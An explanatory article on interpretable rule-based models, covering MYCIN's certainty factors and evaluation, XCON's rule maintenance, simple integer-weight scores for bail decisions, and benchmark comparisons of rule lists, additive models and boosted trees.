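Suppose test results raise the probability of disease A from 50% to 60% and of disease B from 10% to 40%. The certainty factor is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 for B. A program that names the disease with the highest factor would choose B, although A is more likely. MYCIN's builders defended the factors by arguing that any one organism is unlikely before the evidence comes in, so its factor is close to its probability given the evidence. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) analysed the method's assumptions, and MYCIN's builders then accepted that the method might not identify a single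 best diagnosis.

Later work supports that caution. In *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, Heckerman (2013) compared three methods on 20 difficult published cases, including one mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's way of combining rules. A method that models how several diseases can each cause the same symptom came closest to the reference diagnoses. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, eventually recommended an alternative. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman argue that belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

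### MYCIN against physicians

The ten cases in the rounding test came from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). The researchers asked a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods to select difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment based on the same case summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

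Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist would have prescribed the same or considered it a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
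|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's prescriptions were rated acceptable most often, but only two more times than the best specialist's, so the evaluation shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. Everyone's scores were low because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four also wanted a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

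MYCIN never missed a treatable cause, and it didn't get its score by prescribing every drug that might help. It was more selective than the hospital's own doctors, who had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of those.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how coarser factors would have affected MYCIN's score. With five intervals, MYCIN's treatments didn't change in any of these ten cases, so the evaluators would presumably have given it the same 65%. With four or three intervals, one treatment changed. Each case accounts for eight of the 80 ratings, so the score could have moved by at most ten percentage points in either direction.

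MYCIN's builders intended to test it on hospital wards, but nobody did, and they stopped work on its medical rules in 1978. Its scores therefore come from written summaries in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

### Readable rules without reasons

The specialists who helped to write MYCIN could easily examine and criticise its rules, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. People who hadn't written the rules had more trouble, as Clancey found when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules left out most of what a student would want to know, although he had expected them to be self-explanatory.

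One of Clancey's examples is the rule "if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline". It has one condition and anyone can follow it, but it omits the reason: the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to break the rule for a child who might die without the drug. An auditor who sees only the rule can't tell whether it prevents stained teeth or deaths, or whether 8 is the right age.

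Some rule conditions have no medical meaning. One MYCIN rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks too much, but an auditor could easily conclude that alcoholism affects the risk of infection only in adults. A builder who wanted shorter rules could delete the age condition without changing the medical advice for adults, but the program would then ask about small children's drinking. The order of the conditions also matters, because it determines the order in which MYCIN asks its questions, and nothing in the rule explains that order.

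The certainty factors also hide reasons. MYCIN had a rule for burned patients that suggested treating for Pseudomonas but left out several other bacteria that can infect burns. The builders had given Pseudomonas extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's factor therefore combines how likely the infection is with how bad it would be to miss it. An auditor who compared the factor with hospital statistics might think it far too high and lower it, which would be dangerous.

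Clancey's most complicated example is a rule about the level of protein in the fluid around the brain. It divides the level into five ranges and gives separate factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert summed it up by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests one of the other three. This version is much easier to check. It also makes the reason for the rule easier to see, which is that infection stimulates protein production, and a severe or long infection produces more. But it gives no advice for levels between 40 and 100, which the original rule covers, so it would work better as an explanation printed beside the full rule than as a replacement.

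MYCIN's builders added space beside each rule for its author, references and a written justification. This seems worth copying, because a sentence of explanation adds no conditions to a rule and doesn't reduce its accuracy. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each one to a stage of infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have less resistance to infection.

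### XCON and its 6,200 rules

MYCIN was small compared with XCON, also known as R1, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders. McDermott's *R1* (1981) describes how the program added or replaced parts to complete an order, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC had used it regularly since January 1980. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

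XCON still worked satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. If every pair of rules could conflict, there would be about 19 million pairs to check, and over 14 million would include a rule changed that year. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

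XCON probably couldn't have become much smaller by using coarser rules. MYCIN could mistake one bacterium for another and still recommend the right drug, but a computer won't work if XCON specifies the wrong cable. Many of XCON's rules must have existed simply because DEC sold many different parts. For a system like this, dividing the rules into groups that people can check separately is more promising than leaving some out.

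### A few inputs with small whole-number weights

Some researchers have made decision rules crude on purpose. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a score can predict well even if it gives every input the same weight, as long as the builder chooses sensible inputs and knows whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. The direction of each input matters much more than its exact weight. Suppose the best possible score is 2x + y, where x and y have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The equal-weight score x + y has a correlation of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the best one. If the builder gets the direction of y wrong and uses x − y, the correlation falls to 0.32.

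Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, developed a method that keeps some differences between the weights but makes them small whole numbers:

1. Select a few inputs, adding one at a time and always choosing the one that improves the prediction most.
2. Use a standard statistical method to find the best weight for each input.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is, for example, 3 or −3, and round them to whole numbers.

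If the second step gives weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, rescaling them so that the largest is 3 gives 3, 1.75 and −0.75, which round to 3, 2 and −1. If the largest weight allowed is 1, they round to 1, 1 and 0, so the third input has no effect.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 22 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a tumour is malignant. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Scores with at most five inputs and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 92% using all the inputs, 38 on average. Rounding the weights accounted for less than one point of the difference. A much slower program that searches for the best whole-number weights was no more accurate, even with up to six hours for each model.

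All 22 data sets involved problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given inputs. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out tasks such as image recognition, for which five inputs would be far too few.

They also applied the approach to bail decisions, using 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city. The score used only the defendant's age and the number of times the defendant had previously failed to appear in court:

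| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Under one version of the rule, the court releases everyone with fewer than 10.5 points without bail. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date has 12 points and must pay bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record has 8 and is released without it. Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with 69% under the judges, and raise the share who fail to appear only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 inputs did almost exactly as well.

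A reader can audit this table in a minute and see that nobody aged 51 or over can score more than 10, so the rule releases all of them, even those who have missed court many times. A 20-year-old gets as many points for age alone as an older defendant gets for missing two court dates. Whether this is fair is for a court or a legislature to decide, and they can see it in the table. With a model of 64 inputs and 1,000 trees, they would have to run many test cases to find the same pattern.

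The estimates for bail are less certain than those for the 22 data sets, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Jung and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model, then tested how much the results would change if judges had noticed something missing from the records. If this hidden factor doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of failing to appear, the estimated share who fail to appear typically changed by about half a percentage point. If it tripled the odds instead, the change was about one point.

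Jung and colleagues explain the good results by the fact that a yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a cut-off the score falls. Most cases are far enough from the cut-off that a small error in the score makes no difference. They treat the effect of simplifying as random noise added to a better score, and assume that both the scores within each group and the noise follow a bell curve. The AUC of the simple score is then

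Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the better score) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the better score within each group. If the better score has an AUC of 0.90, the simple one has 0.89 when γ is 0.1, 0.87 when γ is 0.25 and 0.82 when γ is 1. Jung and colleagues call the two scores comparable for any γ up to 1, which seems generous, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.82 would matter to most hospitals. But the formula does explain why rounding alone costs so little, because it adds far less noise than leaving out an important input.

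## How do small rule models compare with the most accurate models?

On data that fit in a table, such as medical records or loan applications, the most accurate models are usually black boxes, which are too large or tangled for anyone to follow. Some interpretable models are nearly as accurate, but much of the evidence for this is about additive models, which add up one curve per input, so it doesn't show how accurate short rules are. In a 2026 comparison on 24 real data sets, an additive model scored 0.1 points below the best black box on average, and models made of about 130 weighted rules and other terms scored about one point below that black box. The rule models were far behind on some data sets and ahead on a few small ones.

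### What additive models can and can't do

An additive model of the hospital's urgency score would have one curve for temperature and one for pulse, and would add their values to get the score. An auditor can check each curve separately, but a given pulse has the same effect at every temperature. If a slow pulse lowers the score by 20 for a patient without a fever, it also lowers it by 20 for a patient with a high fever. The model therefore can't include the earlier exception for typhoid, which a single rule with two conditions can express.

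Crisp rules have the opposite weakness, because they can approximate a smooth curve only with many small steps, while an additive model can represent it directly.

The best-known additive model of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It builds its curves in many small steps and can add tables for a few pairs of inputs, which lets it handle some exceptions. An EBM may store thousands of numbers, but people read them as graphs.

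Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared additive models with other common models, including black boxes, on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider this strong evidence, but note that the study left out other relevant interpretable models. They also find it odd that its criteria ranked decision trees low on interpretability. The result offers little reassurance to someone who needs rules, because it mainly concerns additive models, which describe each variable's effect with a curve.

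A builder can estimate how well a sum of curves would reproduce a black box's predictions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn explanations of a black box into curves, add them up and measure how closely the sum matches the black box's predictions on new cases. They prove that if the inputs are independent, one standard type of curve gives the best possible sum, so any remaining error must come from inputs acting in combination. The proof doesn't hold for related inputs, such as temperature and pulse, and on real data other types of curve often did better than the standard one.

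### From one variable to three rules

The case for very small rule models goes back at least to 1993, when Robert Holte tested rules that use a single input in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. Holte's program divides each input into ranges and assigns each range its most common class. It then keeps the input whose rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. On most of the 16 standard data sets he used, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees. This result supported the use of simple rules, but it also suggested that the data sets were easier than researchers had assumed.

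A more famous example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Florida to build a list of three rules and a default:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
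3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and both were right for roughly two people in three. The program that built the list also proves that no other list made from the same conditions scores better on the training data, after a small penalty for each rule. Anyone can see that the list treats a 19-year-old man with a clean record as a likely offender, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and can object to that difference.

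The three-rule list's match with COMPAS would mean little if a better black box could easily beat both. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested six methods, including two powerful black boxes, on seven facts about each of 7,214 people in the COMPAS data. All six had AUCs between 0.728 and 0.731. These records seem to contain little information about who will reoffend beyond what a simple model can find. The three-rule list is therefore a good argument against buying a secret formula for this task, but it doesn't show that three rules would be enough when the data contain more to learn.

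### Decision trees among other interpretable models

Billa and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 12 methods on 216 real data sets, 137 that required predicting a number and 79 that required a yes-or-no answer. They count 16 methods, nine for numbers and seven for yes-or-no answers, because four were used for both. The closest to rule bases are decision trees, which they limited to six conditions per path because deeper trees would be hard to read.

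| | Predicting a number | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | EBM | EBM, by a small margin |
| Ordinary decision trees | In the lowest of three groups, with linear models and nearest neighbours | No clear difference from most other methods |
| Optimal sparse decision trees | Not tested | Slightly less accurate than ordinary trees, but much smaller |
| Clearly worst | None | Naive Bayes, a simple probability model |

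The middle group for numbers contained another additive model, a program that searches for a short formula, and a method that uses powers and products of the inputs.

Trees probably do worse at predicting numbers than at answering yes-or-no questions because each path ends in a single value. A tree with at most six conditions per path has at most 64 endpoints, so it can predict at most 64 different numbers. For a yes-or-no question, the tree only has to choose the right one of two answers, and a rough estimate is often enough for that.

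Trees fell further behind when Billa and colleagues left one quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested the methods on that quarter. This is expected, because a tree's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data. If no house in that data costs more than $500,000, the tree can't predict a price above that. A fuzzy system that averages fixed output numbers has the same limit, because its prediction can't exceed the largest of those numbers.

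Ordinary tree programs choose one condition at a time and never revise it. Programs for optimal sparse trees search over whole trees and penalize each endpoint. In these tests the penalty was between 0.01 and 0.2, so an extra endpoint had to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. This may explain why the trees were so small and slightly less accurate.

The search took about 100 times as long as building an ordinary tree. Billa and colleagues call the extra time an "interpretability tax", but it is small for most purposes, because they limited each method's final training run to five minutes. A few more minutes of computing are worthwhile if a smaller tree saves an auditor an afternoon. The extra time matters more to a builder who has to retrain many models every day.

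Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best from features of the data, such as the number of cases and how much the classes overlap. This worked well for tasks where the answer is a number, but mostly failed for yes-or-no tasks. To find out whether a tree will be accurate enough for a yes-or-no task, a builder therefore has to build one and test it. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy any of these methods loses compared with them.

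### Rule models against boosted trees

Krishnamoorthy's study, published in July 2026, did include black boxes. LightGBM and XGBoost both build boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The study also tested EBM and three more compact methods:

- RuleFit grows many small trees, turns their paths into rules, and gives weights to the most useful rules and inputs.
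- IAIML-R, one of two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, gives weights to single inputs and to patterns of at most two conditions.
- IAIML-A, the other version, can also use arithmetic on pairs of inputs, such as their product.

The averages for the 24 real data sets were:

| Method | AUC | Size |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 tree endpoints |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 tree endpoints |
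| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 rules and inputs |
| IAIML-R | 0.900 | 140 patterns and inputs |
| IAIML-A | 0.898 | 134 patterns, inputs and pair terms |

An AUC of 0.909 means that, given pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, the model puts about 9.1% in the wrong order. RuleFit gets about 10.0% wrong, a tenth more mistakes. That seems a modest loss of accuracy for a model with less than a twentieth as many parts as LightGBM.

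Even the compact models are too large to read quickly. RuleFit's rules typically have three or four conditions each, so 100 rules contain 300 to 400 conditions. Like FLARE, all three methods add up weights, so no single rule determines a prediction.

The averages also hide large differences between data sets:

| Data | Cases | LightGBM | EBM | RuleFit | IAIML-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.781 | 0.843 | 0.798 | 0.852 |
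| Heart disease | 303 | 0.879 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Phone customers who leave | 7,043 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 7,214 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| FICO home loans | 9,871 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.899 |
| Incomes | 48,842 | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.915 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.910 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.833 |

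For wine quality, RuleFit put 14.4% of pairs in the wrong order, 60% more than LightGBM's 9.0%. An average gap of one point is therefore not enough reason to choose a rule model for such a task. For hepatitis and heart disease, IAIML-R did best of the four, probably because large models easily overfit data from a few hundred patients. But only about 32 of the 155 hepatitis patients were in the smaller class, so chance could explain much of the lead on hepatitis.

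Additive models should be considered separately from rules. On both the home loan and income data, the additive model EBM was within 0.3 points of LightGBM, while the rule models RuleFit and IAIML-R were 0.7 to 2.4 points behind.

### Inputs that matter only together

Rules should have an advantage when two inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose half of all patients have a high level of blood marker A, half have a high level of marker B, and a patient is at risk if exactly one of the two is high. Half of the patients with a high A are at risk, and so are half of those with a low A, so knowing A alone doesn't help predict risk. Neither does knowing B alone, but knowing both is enough to tell whether a patient is at risk.

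Krishnamoorthy's program looks for such pairs by calculating

information from the pair − information from A − information from B.

In this example the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible for a yes-or-no answer. Two rules solve the problem: "if A is high and B is low, then at risk" and "if A is low and B is high, then at risk". No sum of one curve for A and one for B can do this, because the two at-risk combinations would together get the same total as the two safe ones.

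A program that adds one condition at a time can easily miss these rules, since neither marker looks useful on its own. In Krishnamoorthy's tests on all 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial, a version of the method with 42 patterns and no search for pairs had an average AUC of 0.821. Including inputs that matter mainly in pairs raised it to 0.897, while LightGBM reached 0.917. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from using patterns therefore came from a poor search. These results probably exaggerate the benefit for ordinary data, because Krishnamoorthy designed several of the artificial data sets around hidden pairs.

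On one of these, with two important pairs among 100 inputs, IAIML-R had an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.870 for LightGBM. On another, where the answer depended on combinations of three inputs, all six methods did little better than guessing.

### Foundation models for tables

Foundation models for tables are now more accurate than Krishnamoorthy's black boxes on some tables. They are large neural networks that researchers train in advance on a huge number of data sets, often artificial ones, so that they can make predictions on a new table without the usual training. TabPFN, published in *Nature* in 2025, beat tuned boosted trees on data sets with up to 10,000 rows.

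Neither Billa and colleagues nor Krishnamoorthy tested a model like TabPFN, so the gap between rules and the best available model may be larger than one point. On data like the COMPAS records, the gap would probably stay small because the data contain too little information for a better model to predict much more accurately. The small medical data sets are harder to judge. Rule models beat boosted trees on some of them, but TabPFN is also meant to be strongest on small tables.

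### The argument from many equally good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate models usually have to be complex, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He also wrote that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the existence of many equally accurate models largely removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. If thousands of different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin thinks Breiman missed this because computers at the time couldn't search for the best small decision tree, and he judged all trees by the ones his own program, CART, could find.

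Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into mathematics. They call a model good if its training error is at most a chosen amount above the lowest possible one. Suppose a share r of all models is good, and m of the models are simple. If the simple models were a random selection, the chance that at least one of them is good would be about

1 − (1 − r)^m.

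If 1% of models are good (r = 1%) and there are 526 simple models (m = 526), the chance that at least one simple model is good is 99.5%. If only one model in a thousand is good, it takes about 5,000 simple models to reach the same chance. There are usually far more than 5,000 possible short rule lists, so the chance that at least one of them is good looks very high.

Simple models are not a random selection, however, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore prove a second result, which assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes in a model have only small effects on its error. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

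The requirement that a simple model closely match a complex one is hard to meet with short rules. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well one type of function can approximate another, including functions that give one constant answer in each region, as a set of crisp rules does. With d inputs and N regions on a fixed grid, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many regions with one input, 16 times as many with four and 1,024 times as many with ten. A short rule list can therefore come close to a complex model if only a few inputs matter or if the answer changes in a few large steps. If ten inputs each have a gradual effect, an additive model is a much better candidate.

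### Why noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why many models are often equally good. Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the inputs can't predict, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job.

Suppose two models get 10% and 15% of cases wrong, and somebody then reverses a random 20% of the yes-or-no answers. If ρ is the share of reversed answers, each model's error becomes

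ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error.

The error rates rise to 26% and 29%, so the gap between the models shrinks from five points to three. The gap also becomes harder to measure, because with 1,000 test cases the standard error of the better model's measured error rate rises from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Noise also makes complex models overfit more. A builder who notices this on held-out data will switch to a simpler type of model, such as a tree with fewer levels. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, the best decision tree depth fell. They also show on 19 data sets that simpler model types contain a larger share of good models, so an even simpler type may do just as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that with enough noise, models of very different complexity can be equally good.

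Rudin saw this in practice while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. No complex method did better than a simple weighted sum. The power company's engineers could understand the sum, so they could point out problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate. This benefit is missed when people compare only finished models.

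Rudin also quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). On one data set, all models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well, and Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin considers it normal. But a scorecard adds up points, so this result is another success for additive models.

### Limits of the argument

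Rudin restricts the claim to noisy problems, which excludes most work with images and language. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise and a complex model can keep improving. Rules are also hard to use with images because they need inputs that mean something to people. A nurse can judge a rule that depends on a patient's temperature, but not one that depends on the brightness of a single pixel.

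Noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for short rules to match the most accurate models. Every method in Krishnamoorthy's study had a perfect AUC for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, a task with a simple pattern and hardly any noise. LightGBM was far ahead on wine ratings, which are surely noisy because they depend on people's taste.

Rudin also counts some models as simple that an auditor of rules might not, including additive models and optimised decision trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Rudin sees a "world of difference" between optimised trees and those built by CART. In Billa and colleagues' tests, the optimal trees were smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate, so the difference may be mainly in size.

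The advantage of simple models can shrink as data accumulate, because a complex model overfits less when it has more cases to learn from. Adding a blood test to a hospital's records can also make some outcomes that looked random predictable, and the best model may then need more rules. A hospital that chose a small rule base because no other model was more accurate should therefore repeat the comparison from time to time.

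*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods as a quick test of whether a simple model is likely to exist. If they perform about equally well, it probably does. They do so on the COMPAS data but not on the wine data. But the test can mislead a builder who wants rules. On the income data, boosted trees and EBM were within 0.3 points of each other, while all three compact methods were roughly one to two points behind. The builder should therefore include a rule learner among the methods tested.

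Models that perform "about equally well" can still differ by many mistakes. If a hospital sorts 100,000 patients a year and accepts any model within one percentage point of the best in accuracy, it may accept 1,000 extra mistakes each year. Whether that matters depends on what the mistakes lead to, such as a longer wait or a missed infection.

Equally accurate models can also be wrong about different people. Two models that are each wrong about 26% of cases could disagree on as many as 52% of them. Semenova and colleagues find that good models tend to disagree more as noise increases, so the choice of model matters most to individuals on the same noisy data where simple rules compare best with other models. Replacing a black box with an equally accurate rule list might not change how many defendants are wrongly detained, but it might change which ones. An auditor should therefore compare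 the two models case by case and check whether the new mistakes fall mainly on one group.
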